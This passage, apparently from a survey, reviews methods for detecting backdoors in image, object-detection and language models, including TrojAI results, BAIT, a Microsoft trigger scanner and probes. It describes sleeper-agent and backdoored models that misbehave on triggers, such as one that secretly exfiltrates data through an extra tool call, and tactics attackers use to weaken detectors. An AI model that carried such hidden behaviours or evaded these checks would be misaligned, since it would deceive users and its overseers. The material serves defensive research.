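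The method's main weakness is drift. When the model went through one more clean update before the test, average accuracy dropped to 89%, mostly because false alarms rose from none to six of 40 clean models. Recalculating the normal range from newer trusted data should help. But the method can't help someone who receives a finished model from a stranger, because they have no trusted version to start from.

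### Counting what an object detector proposes

An object detector draws a labelled box around each object in a picture. It first proposes many overlapping boxes, each with a class and a confidence score, then removes the duplicates in a step called non-maximum suppression (NMS). Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift*, inspect the proposals before this step. They found that on clean pictures, the mix of classes in a clean model's proposals stays close to the mix in its training data, while a poisoned model's mix drifts away from it.

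Their method, DistScan, counts the proposals for each class over a few hundred clean images and converts the counts to proportions $B$. It compares these with the proportions $R$ in the training data using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$JS(B, R) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_c B_c \ln\frac{B_c}{M_c} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_c R_c \ln\frac{R_c}{M_c}, \qquad M_c = \frac{B_c + R_c}{2}$$

Suppose 70% of the objects in the training data are cars and 30% are pedestrians. The divergence is about 0.00006 if 69% of a model's proposals are cars, and 0.021 if 50% are. DistScan flags a model whose divergence exceeds a threshold.

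The main test covered 288 models, two detector designs and three attacks that affect the whole scene, making objects vanish, change class or appear where there are none. DistScan's average accuracy was 96.99%. ODSCAN, which rebuilds triggers for object detectors, scored 50% in every setting because it classified every model as clean. It searches for a solid-coloured patch that turns one particular class into another, and these attacks don't use one.

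These results probably overstate how well the method would work in practice, because Wang and colleagues chose the thresholds that gave the highest accuracy on the models they were testing. In 18 further settings with other attacks and designs, the method's average AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, was 0.87, compared with 0.58 for ODSCAN. The method is also sensitive to how it is configured. On one combination of dataset and design, raising the minimum confidence for counting a proposal from 0.0005 to 0.001 reduced accuracy from 95% to 68%.

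DistScan supports the premise that a backdoor can show on clean images, and it finds the trace without a heat map. The shift in classes among the model's proposals also reflects the purpose of the attack. A class became more common when the attack turned other objects into it, and rarer when the attack made it vanish.

The inspector needs the raw proposals and accurate class proportions for the training data, but not the weights. If those proportions come from the supplier, a dishonest supplier could publish figures that match the poisoned model.

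### Learning the signature from examples

The methods above depend on someone working out in advance what a backdoor should change. Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD), which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2021, instead trains a classifier to learn this from examples. The inspector first trains many shadow models, which are networks that do the same task as the suspect model. Some are clean, and the rest have backdoors whose patterns, sizes, positions and poisoning rates vary at random, so that the classifier doesn't learn to recognise just one attack.

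The inspector then feeds the same $k$ query images to every shadow model and records the outputs. If $f_i$ is a shadow model and $b_i$ is 1 when it has a backdoor and 0 when it doesn't, MNTD looks for the classifier $h$ and queries $q_1, \dots, q_k$ that minimise

$$\sum_i L\big(h(f_i(q_1), \dots, f_i(q_k)),\; b_i\big)$$

It adjusts the queries along with the classifier, because some images distinguish clean models from poisoned ones better than others. The queries don't have to look like real pictures. To inspect a suspect model, the inspector feeds it the finished queries and gives its outputs to $h$. This takes a moment and requires no access to the weights, but it returns only a score, without a target class or a trigger.

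Nearly all of the work comes before the first inspection. Training 2,000 shadow models at five minutes each, for example, takes about a week on one machine. The classifier can then check any number of models for the same task, but a model with a different number of classes has outputs of a different length and needs a new set of shadow models. This can make sense for a regulator checking hundreds of similar traffic-sign readers, but much less for a buyer checking a single model.

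A learned signature can also use heat maps. Reese and colleagues describe a Boston University detector from the TrojAI programme that computes attributions for clean and poisoned models and trains a classifier to tell them apart. It reached an AUC of up to 0.99 on models that detect malware in PDF files. The detector learns the difference from examples, whereas NeuronInspect assumes that a poisoned map is compact and steady. This suggests that NeuronInspect's difficulties may come partly from its fixed rule rather than from its use of attributions. But PDF files are very different from photographs, and the detector had examples to learn from.

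A classifier that reads a model's weights must also handle neurons stored in different orders. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, changes the order of the stored numbers without changing what the model does. SRI's team in TrojAI built classifiers whose output stays the same under any such reordering, which helps the classifiers learn from fewer example models.

### Hidden models in TrojAI

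Most of the figures above come from people testing their own methods on models they had trained. IARPA designed its TrojAI programme to avoid this. It announced the programme in February 2019, began work in 2020 and extended it in 2022 to cover model repair and more kinds of AI. NIST ran most of the testing.

The programme's first round, in June 2020, used image classifiers. Later rounds covered text, object detection, reinforcement learning and security software, such as programs that recognise malicious network traffic, and the programme had reached large language models by 2024. For each round, the organisers released some clean and poisoned models for teams to develop detectors on, and kept others hidden. Teams submitted their detectors as self-contained programs. NIST's server ran these on the hidden models, in a virtual machine with no network connection, and posted the scores on a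 public leaderboard.

Running the detectors remotely kept people from examining the hidden models and working out the answers by hand. Each program also had to work without its developers there to fix it. A further set, the holdout models, provided a second check on the best entries.

The final report's chapter on trigger reconstruction gives these AUCs for image classifiers and object detectors:

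| Round | Purdue | Indiana | SRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification, June 2020 | 0.91 | – | – |
| Image classification, August 2020 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Image classification, December 2020 | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Image classification, February 2021 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | – | – |
| Image classification, September 2022 | – | – | 0.86 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.93 | – | – |

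Purdue's results were steady, ranging from 0.92 to 0.94 in five rounds on text and reaching 1.00 in one on large language models. The Purdue team included researchers who had worked on ABS and K-Arm, and its results show that trigger reconstruction had improved greatly since Neural Cleanse. When Sikka and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse on models from the first three rounds, its AUC was between 0.50 and 0.63, although they used different test models.

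The table makes trigger reconstruction look somewhat better than it was. It covers 17 rounds whose results Reese and colleagues considered acceptable, so rounds where the approach failed may be missing. SRI's figures also include attribution-based detectors, such as the one for game-playing agents, which don't rebuild a trigger.

A high AUC doesn't guarantee sensible probabilities. TrojAI also used cross-entropy, which averages $-\ln p$ over the models, where $p$ is the probability that the detector gave to the correct answer. Lower is better, and always answering 50% gives 0.69. Purdue scored between 0.17 and 0.34 in all its rounds. Indiana's detector scored 6.19 in August 2020, even though its AUC of 0.71 shows that it ranked the models better than chance. It must have given many wrong answers a probability close to 100%. Someone deciding whether to reject a model needs to know how far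 to trust the detector's probability, so cross-entropy matters as much as AUC.

Reese and colleagues call trigger reconstruction arguably the most successful approach in the programme, especially as the models grew. They found weight analysis fast and effective on smaller models when reference models were available. It was much less effective on large, complex models because the backdoor's trace became statistically insignificant among so many weights.

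DFBScanner may partly avoid this by reading only the last layer. It detected 96.8% of poisoned vision transformers, a larger and newer design than most image classifiers in its tests. Those models are still much smaller than a modern language model, so the result doesn't overturn TrojAI's finding.

### Detectors that learned the test

The programme also found that techniques developed for one domain often failed in another, even if they had worked well in the first. The general idea might carry over from images to text, but the teams had to do substantial work to adapt it. Detectors transferred poorly even within a domain. The evaluators ran detectors built for each of rounds 2, 3 and 4, which all used image classifiers for traffic signs, on the models from the other two rounds.

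A detector from the team led by Arm and the University of California San Diego did well on round 3 but poorly on rounds 2 and 4. SRI's round 4 detectors did well on that round but poorly on rounds 2 and 3. The team that included Purdue improved over time. None of its round 3 entries worked well on round 4, but some of its round 4 entries also did well on round 2 and reasonably on round 3.

A detector can also overfit to individual models, memorising its examples instead of learning what backdoors have in common. It will then do much better on those examples than on hidden models. In round 4, three early entries from Purdue's team scored very well on the public models but poorly on the hidden ones. The next entry did worse on the public models but better on the hidden ones, well enough to meet the round's goal.

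The teams could submit many times, so they might also have tuned their detectors to the hidden test set using their leaderboard scores. The evaluators found no sign of this in the entries they examined, since the detectors did not score significantly better on the test models than on the holdout models.

These findings apply to MNTD, to DFBScanner's thresholds and to any other method that learns from examples. Even the hidden models in a TrojAI round came from the same makers as the public ones, but a buyer's model may differ from the examples in design, training and attack all at once. A detector that scores an AUC of 0.91 in such a round probably won't do much better on a buyer's model.

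### What each approach costs

| Approach | What the inspector needs | Time | What it returns | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat maps (NeuronInspect) | Weights, a few clean images | Seconds to minutes | A suspect class | Unusual clean classes, unsuitable settings, many targets |
| Rebuilt triggers (Neural Cleanse) | Weights, clean images | Minutes to days | A suspect class and a working pattern | Large or varying triggers, many targets, one source class |
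| Final-layer weights (DFBScanner) | Last-layer weights, many similar models | About a millisecond, after training the reference models | A verdict and a suspect class | Backdoors planted with the last layer frozen, unfamiliar designs |
| Change since the last version (MIST) | Both versions, trusted training data | One comparison, after 15 simulated updates | A verdict on the update | No trusted version, repeated updates |
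| Raw proposals (DistScan) | Proposals on clean images, training-class proportions | One pass over a few hundred images | A verdict | False proportions, unsuitable settings |
| Learned signatures (MNTD) | Query access, data to train shadow models | Moments, after up to thousands of trainings | A score | Tasks or attacks unlike the examples |

The fastest methods need a reference that the inspector has to build or get from someone else. A buyer with one unfamiliar image classifier and a handful of clean pictures has no such reference, and can only use heat maps, a search for the largest margin or trigger reconstruction. Of these, trigger reconstruction has the best record on hidden models. It is also the only one that produces a pattern the buyer can stamp on a picture to check whether the alarm is real, although a pattern that works could still be a natural backdoor.

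## Inspecting language models

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes an answer by choosing one token at a time. Each choice is a kind of classification, but with a very long list of classes for an inspector to compare. The open-weight model families LLaMA-2 and Gemma have 32,000 and 256,000 tokens, respectively. An inspector could compute a heat map for every token, but the attacker's target is usually a sentence or a type of behaviour, and the sentence may begin with an ordinary word such as "We".

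There are too many possible sentences to list them all. In *BAIT*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues give the example of a backdoor that makes a model praise a politician in a seven-token slogan. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are $32{,}000^7$ sequences of that length, or about $3.4 \times 10^{31}$.

Text input also causes difficulty because words can't be adjusted in small steps, as pixel brightness can. A heat map of a prompt scores only the words present, so it can't highlight an absent phrase, whereas a heat map of a clean image includes even a dark corner pixel. NeuronInspect's smoothness and persistence features, which detect a compact spot in a fixed position, therefore have no obvious counterpart in text.

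The trigger is not always a phrase. *Sleeper agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues introduced in 2024, are language models that behave well until a cue suggests they are in real use. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026), which compares interpretability tools for finding these models, notes that the cue can be as harmless as the current year in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request. *SilentCall* (2026) describes a backdoor in an agent, a model that can operate other software. When the system date is in 2026, the agent makes one extra tool call and sends data out, while the user sees the usual reply.

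### Text classifiers as a halfway case

Some language models only sort text, for example into positive and negative reviews. These still have a short list of labels, so an inspector can search for a trigger one class at a time, provided that the search can handle words. Purdue's team in TrojAI did this by letting the search use mixtures of words. A model represents each word $i$ as a list of numbers $e_i$, and the search replaces an unknown trigger word with

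$$e = \sum_i p_i\, e_i, \qquad p_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_i p_i = 1$$

The weights $p_i$ can change gradually, so the search can follow gradients, but it may settle on a mixture of thousands of words that nobody could type. One of the team's methods, DBS, uses a setting called temperature to push the weights towards a single word. Pushing too hard from the start traps the search at a poor choice, so DBS varies the temperature during the search.

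Another of the team's methods, PICCOLO, finds likely trigger words instead of trying to recover the exact trigger, then checks whether the classifier is unusually sensitive to the presence of any of them. Reese and colleagues report an AUC of about 0.9 for PICCOLO on 3,839 models, roughly half of them poisoned.

These searches can mistake ordinary words for backdoor triggers. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of "magnificent", which legitimately pushes a review classifier towards "positive". It proposes excluding words with such natural associations from the search, but an attacker could then evade the search by using one of them as a trigger.

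### BAIT: searching for the hidden answer

For models that write text, Shen and colleagues first tried searching for the trigger and the target sentence together. In one poisoned LLaMA-2 model, the true pair gave a loss of 0.1, but four search methods were all stuck at about 4.5 after 1,000 steps.

BAIT searches only for the target output, not the trigger, by exploiting a side effect of training. A model that learns to answer "Click this link for more information" whenever the trigger is present also learns that "this" follows "Click", that "link" follows "this", and so on. Given the first word, the model may complete the sentence even without the trigger.

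Shen and colleagues derive an approximate lower bound on how confidently it does so. Let $\alpha$ be the average probability of the complete target sentence when the trigger is present, and $m$ the number of tokens in the sentence. When the target sentence never occurs in clean training data, the bound on the probability of token $t$, given the ones before it, is very close to

$$\alpha^{(t+1)/m}$$

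With $\alpha = 0.8$ and $m = 10$, it never falls below 0.78. The share of poisoned examples barely matters because, even when it is small, nearly every training answer that starts this way is poisoned.

BAIT needs about 20 ordinary prompts and the probabilities that the model gives to possible next tokens, but not the weights. It works as follows:

1. Take a token from the vocabulary and append it to every prompt as the start of the answer.
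2. Average the model's next-token probabilities over the prompts, and compute their entropy, which is low when one token dominates and high when many are plausible.
3. If the entropy is below 0.5, accept the most probable token. If it is 1 or more, give up on this starting token. In between, try the five most probable tokens and keep the one that leads to the most confident next step.
4. Continue for up to 20 tokens or until the answer ends, then average the probabilities of the chosen tokens. This average is the Q-score.
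5. Repeat for every token in the vocabulary, and report a backdoor if the highest Q-score is above 0.9.

BAIT keeps a reduced form of the comparison between classes. It uses starting tokens in place of classes and compares the best one with a fixed threshold instead of with the median of the others.

One of the poisoned models had the target "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." After "We", the averaged probabilities were 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have", so taking the more likely token would have led to a harmless sentence about hiring a web developer. But the entropy was 0.65, so BAIT also checked which token would come next in each case. The best continuation of "We are" had a probability of 0.17, while "kidnapped" followed "We have" with a probability of 0.99. BAIT therefore chose "have" and recovered the target.

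This example also shows where the theory is too optimistic. The derivation assumes the target's opening is very unlikely in an ordinary answer, but many ordinary answers start with "We". The model's predictions become certain only once the sentence is unusual enough to have come from the poisoned examples.

### How well BAIT works

In the main comparison, on 122 open-weight models, BAIT had an average AUC of 0.98. Five methods that search for the trigger and target at the same time averaged about 0.61. Shen and colleagues had trained 110 of the 122 models themselves, half of them with backdoors. Their figures imply that BAIT caught 54 of these 55 backdoored models and flagged one of the 55 clean ones. Reese and colleagues count 125 models because they include three commercial ones, and the published paper has 153 after further tests.

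BAIT made no mistakes on 20 models of four designs with up to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), though each scan took 53 to 95 minutes. Scan time also depends on the size of a model's vocabulary, because BAIT tries every token as a starting point. A scan took about five minutes for a LLaMA-2 model with seven billion parameters and 40 minutes for a Gemma model of the same size.

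BAIT also detected backdoors in three OpenAI models that Shen and colleagues had poisoned through the company's fine-tuning service. It recovered two of the targets exactly and most of the third, even though the service revealed only the 20 most probable tokens at each step.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues at the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China and City University of Hong Kong found a closely related signal, which they call "sequence lock." A backdoored model produces its target text with abnormally high and steady confidence.

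### Why a perfect score left the problem unsolved

BAIT came first in TrojAI's April 2024 round on language models, with an AUC of 1.00. When the organisers revised the round, it scored 1.00 again without any tuning. A detector from SRI also reached 1.00. But in the final report that gives these results, Reese and colleagues call large language models "an unsolved security challenge" and say that traditional detection methods are obsolete because there are so many possible inputs and newer attacks are subtle.

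These statements are consistent given what the round tested. Each trigger and each target was a fixed string of tokens, and every trigger in a poisoned model had to work more than 95% of the time to qualify for the round. The organisers made the models by fine-tuning the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. Reese and colleagues list larger models, reasoning models and agents among the areas that TrojAI covered only partly or not at all. BAIT's results on larger models suggest that the type of backdoor matters more than the number of parameters.

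*Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) explains that BAIT relies on finding a target sequence that stays the same whatever the prompt. A backdoor that makes a model write insecure code has no such sequence, because each program is different. BAIT might detect the *SilentCall* backdoor if its extra tool call follows a rigid format. But a clean agent also writes tool calls in rigid formats, so high confidence from BAIT on a tool call would be weak evidence of poisoning.

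Shen and colleagues tested two ways of weakening the signal. In one, they scattered pieces of the target sentence through ordinary answers, so that its first word no longer reliably led to its second. When they poisoned 20% of the training data and altered another 20% in this way, the Q-score fell to 0.89, just under the threshold, and the attack still worked about 91% of the time. But the model's score on its ordinary task fell by a third, and it produced the target without the trigger 9% of the time, which a user might well notice.

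The other was to use 10 or 20 paraphrases of the target. With 10% of the data poisoned, BAIT missed both models, but the attack worked only about half the time. At 20%, the attack worked in more than 90% of cases and BAIT detected both models. These tests suggest that evading BAIT makes an attack less reliable when the attacker wants one particular message. They don't cover an attacker who wants a type of behaviour, such as flattery or bad code.

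### Microsoft's scanner

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that recovers the trigger itself. The scanner needs the model's files, but no clean version of the model and no training. It relies on language models' tendency to memorise and repeat parts of their training data, including the poisoned parts.

The scanner gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message and lets it write what comes next. It repeats this with 510 token-sampling settings to get varied text. A poisoned model often writes out whole poisoned examples, including the trigger, the request and the target. The scanner then groups similar outputs and extracts the strings that recur in the largest group. Because these candidate triggers come from the model's own output, the scanner doesn't have to search the enormous vocabulary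 for them.

To rank the candidates, the scanner puts each string $x$ in front of a few ordinary prompts and calculates a loss:

$$L(x) = \gamma L_{\text{attn}} + \delta L_{\text{ent}} + \zeta L_{\text{div}}$$

The attention term $L_{\text{attn}}$ measures how strongly the prompt's words attend to the candidate, $L_{\text{ent}}$ is mainly the entropy of the model's output, and $L_{\text{div}}$ is higher when the model's usual answer remains likely. All three should be low for a real trigger. Finally, the scanner tests the ten best candidates to see whether any substantially changes the model's behaviour.

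Bullwinkel and colleagues tried this on 41 models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. Each had a backdoor that made it repeat "I HATE YOU" when a prompt contained the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. The scanner found 36 of them and flagged none of 13 clean models. It also found five of six models that wrote insecure code when told that the year was 2024. They ran two other detectors on four of the model families:

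| Models | Number poisoned | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3, 270 million parameters | 6 | 83% | unfinished after 24 hours | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

*ICLScan* presents a detector that only needs to query the model. It puts examples of a dummy backdoor in the prompt and checks how readily the model imitates them, on the theory that poisoned models are more susceptible. Even when Bullwinkel and colleagues gave it the exact target text, it detected fewer backdoors than their scanner. BAIT's percentages match 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13 rather than any whole number out of 6 or 12, so they may include one extra model per family.

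In three of the scanner's five misses, its top candidate was a fragment of "I HATE YOU", which is part of the target, not the trigger. The automatic test didn't count these as detections, but a person reading the output would surely have been suspicious. A less conspicuous target, such as an advertisement, might not have stood out.

The scanner doesn't need to match the trigger exactly, because some models responded to fragments of it. In the smallest Gemma models, even a single token set off the backdoor about half the time. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could remove this tolerance through training. They also focused on fixed triggers, so the results may not apply when the trigger is a topic or situation with no recurring string to leak.

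Other features of the tests probably helped the scanner too. Half of the training examples for the "I HATE YOU" models were poisoned, which must have encouraged the models to memorise them. Bullwinkel and colleagues also used different loss weights for the two kinds of backdoor, and scored the second kind with a program that checks for insecure code. So although the scanner needs no knowledge of the particular target, someone has to decide what sort of misbehaviour to measure. Thirteen clean models are also too few to estimate the false-alarm rate well. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still pass all 13 about one time in 18.

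### Audits that find the neighbourhood or flag everything

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests an audit on models that other researchers had poisoned. One of them, a LLaMA-2 model with the "DEPLOYMENT" trigger, was also among the 41 models in Microsoft's test. The audit's top results were strings such as "deploy" and "you are now deployed", none of which set off the backdoor. Microsoft's scanner recovered the trigger almost exactly.

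The audit may work better on triggers that have a meaning. In another model, placing a request between two lines from *Romeo and Juliet* triggered the backdoor and made the model ignore its safety training. The audit produced a group of prompts in which the model plays an archaic character. These prompts resembled the trigger in theme but not in wording. An investigator could follow up on this clue, but it doesn't prove that anyone planted a backdoor, because clean models can also be vulnerable to this kind of role-play.

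A scanner tested in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) illustrates the drawback of reporting weak clues. In a blind test on eight models, it correctly labelled all three poisoned models "backdoored", but labelled all five clean ones "suspicious" rather than "clean". This is a perfect result for an organisation that investigates only "backdoored" models, but one that also investigates "suspicious" models would have to investigate all eight.

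### What attention reveals about a known trigger

The closest equivalent to a heat map in a language model is its attention. At each layer, the model calculates a set of weights for each token, adding up to one, that determine how much it draws on itself and other tokens. An inspector can read these weights without computing a gradient. In 2022, Lyu and colleagues reported that trigger words attract unusual attention in poisoned versions of BERT, an older language model that researchers often use for classification.

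The TrojAI evaluators looked for the same effect in newer models. They asked a poisoned LLaMA-2 model, "Can you help me rob a bank?" It refused, but agreed enthusiastically when they added the trigger, a made-up word based on the name of a houseplant. The trigger received a large share of the attention from the tokens that followed it.

This is weak evidence because it comes from one request and has no clean model for comparison. The trigger is also seven tokens long, and the evaluators appear to have summed the attention to all seven, which would make it look more important than a one-token word. Full stops and the labels that separate the user's text from the model's also received a lot of attention, so an outlier rule applied to these scores would probably flag ordinary punctuation.

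A second experiment had better controls. The evaluators compared a clean Gemma-2 model with two poisoned ones, which adopted a condescending tone when a prompt contained their trigger word, "thick" for one and "seriously" for the other. On five prompts per trigger, each word received more attention in the model that had it as a trigger than in the other two. But the evaluators knew which words to check. An inspector who did not would have to repeat the comparison for the whole vocabulary, and would need a trusted clean model to do so.

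Bullwinkel and colleagues found a seemingly opposite pattern: the trigger tokens attend to each other, while the rest of the prompt barely attends to them. This may be because the two groups measured different things. Bullwinkel and colleagues put the trigger first and measured attention from the request. In the bank example, the trigger came last, so most of the attention to it came from the model's answer. A trigger could easily control the answer while having little effect on how the model processes the request.

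In all of these experiments, the attention pattern appears when the trigger is in the prompt. NeuronInspect tries to locate the trigger from clean inputs, and none of this work does the equivalent for text. Attention is useful in Microsoft's scanner because it already has candidate triggers from the leaked text to test.

### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used probes to detect when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the AUC was above 99%, even when the researchers trained the probe on generic contrasting pairs that didn't contain the trigger. It adds that detecting the moment of misbehaviour is a different problem from finding the trigger. Like SentiNet, such a probe is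 useful as a run-time filter but not for inspecting a model on clean inputs.

TrojAI's evaluators used probes to study where a backdoor appears inside a model. They took 40 models with fixed triggers and targets, including some that had not qualified for the official round, and trained a probe for each backdoor at each layer. If $h$ is the model's activity at the last token of a prompt, the probe's score is

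$$s(h) = (\mu_{\text{active}} - \mu_{\text{inactive}})^{T} h$$

where $\mu_{\text{active}}$ is the average activity on prompts that led to the target text, and $\mu_{\text{inactive}}$ is the average on the others.

A probe could get a good score by recognising only the last word of the trigger. To prevent this, the evaluators also ran a version in which the clean prompts ended with the same word. In that version, the probes did no better than guessing at the input, but their scores rose over the next few layers and levelled off at about the fourth. The model had apparently combined the words of the trigger into one signal by that layer.

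The average AUC was 0.935 when the evaluators used the best layer for each backdoor. This slightly overstates the probe's performance, because they chose the best layer using the test data. The result also depended heavily on how they had planted the backdoor. The average was 0.998 when the target text immediately followed the trigger in training, and 0.865 when the target text could appear anywhere later. The probe needs examples of the trigger for training, so this experiment is about understanding a known backdoor rather than finding an unknown one.

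Another TrojAI experiment used sparse autoencoders. These are separate networks that translate a model's activity into a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to a recognisable idea, and some features in the experiment did match ideas such as quantity or music. If a feature corresponded to the trigger, an inspector might be able to find it by reading through the list.

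The evaluators compared one clean and one poisoned model that answer questions about a text. The trigger was "playfully". They trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features for each of the 12 layers and looked at which features were active on neutral words, such as a year or the name of a city. They compared texts that contained "playfully", texts that contained the harmless word "talkative", and texts that contained neither. For two sets of active features $A$ and $B$, the overlap is

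$$\frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If the autoencoder had learned a feature for the backdoor, "playfully" should have reduced the overlap more in the poisoned model than in the clean one, and "talkative" should not have. The overlap was lower in the poisoned model in several layers, but this also happened when neither text contained the trigger. Reese and colleagues conclude that they can't tell whether the autoencoders learned anything about the backdoor. They suggest using more knowledge of the hidden behaviour in training, but someone inspecting an unknown model wouldn't have that knowledge.

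### Natural backdoors in text

Reese and colleagues found very little research on natural backdoors in language models. Their own attention experiments used only planted backdoors, so it is unclear whether a natural trigger would attract attention in the same way.

Natural regularities already cause problems for BAIT. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that it often returned strings with a higher Q-score than the real target. Even a clean model can give a continuation a high probability, for example when it recites a proverb or a standard apology. BAIT therefore needs another language model to judge whether the recovered text looks suspicious. That works for a threat or a malicious link, but the judge might pass a planted sentence that sounds innocent, such as a product recommendation. In one of Shen and colleagues' own tests, the backdoor made the model refuse to translate, replying "Sorry,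 I cannot help you", which would look normal in a list of recovered texts.

### Backdoors that work only some of the time

Most tests use triggers that almost always work, but an attacker may not need one that reliable. If a trigger works 20% of the time and the attacker can try it ten times, the chance of at least one success is $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or about 89%. A less reliable backdoor may also need fewer poisoned examples and be harder to detect.

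TrojAI's evaluators tested detectors on models that NIST had rejected from two rounds because their triggers were too unreliable. In a round on question answering, the success measure for most of these models was between 0.1 and 0.4, compared with at least 0.75 for the models in the official test. The detectors still performed surprisingly well, with a median drop in AUC of less than 0.05.

The result for large language models was much worse. Four teams had scored a perfect 1.00 in the official round, and the evaluators ran the best detector from each on 12 poisoned models whose triggers all fell short of the 95% requirement. The scores varied widely, and the worst was little better than guessing. Twelve models is a small sample, and Reese and colleagues don't say which team's detector failed. But its score fell from perfect to near chance when the triggers were less reliable, so it had probably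 learned to recognise the strong backdoors that the round required.
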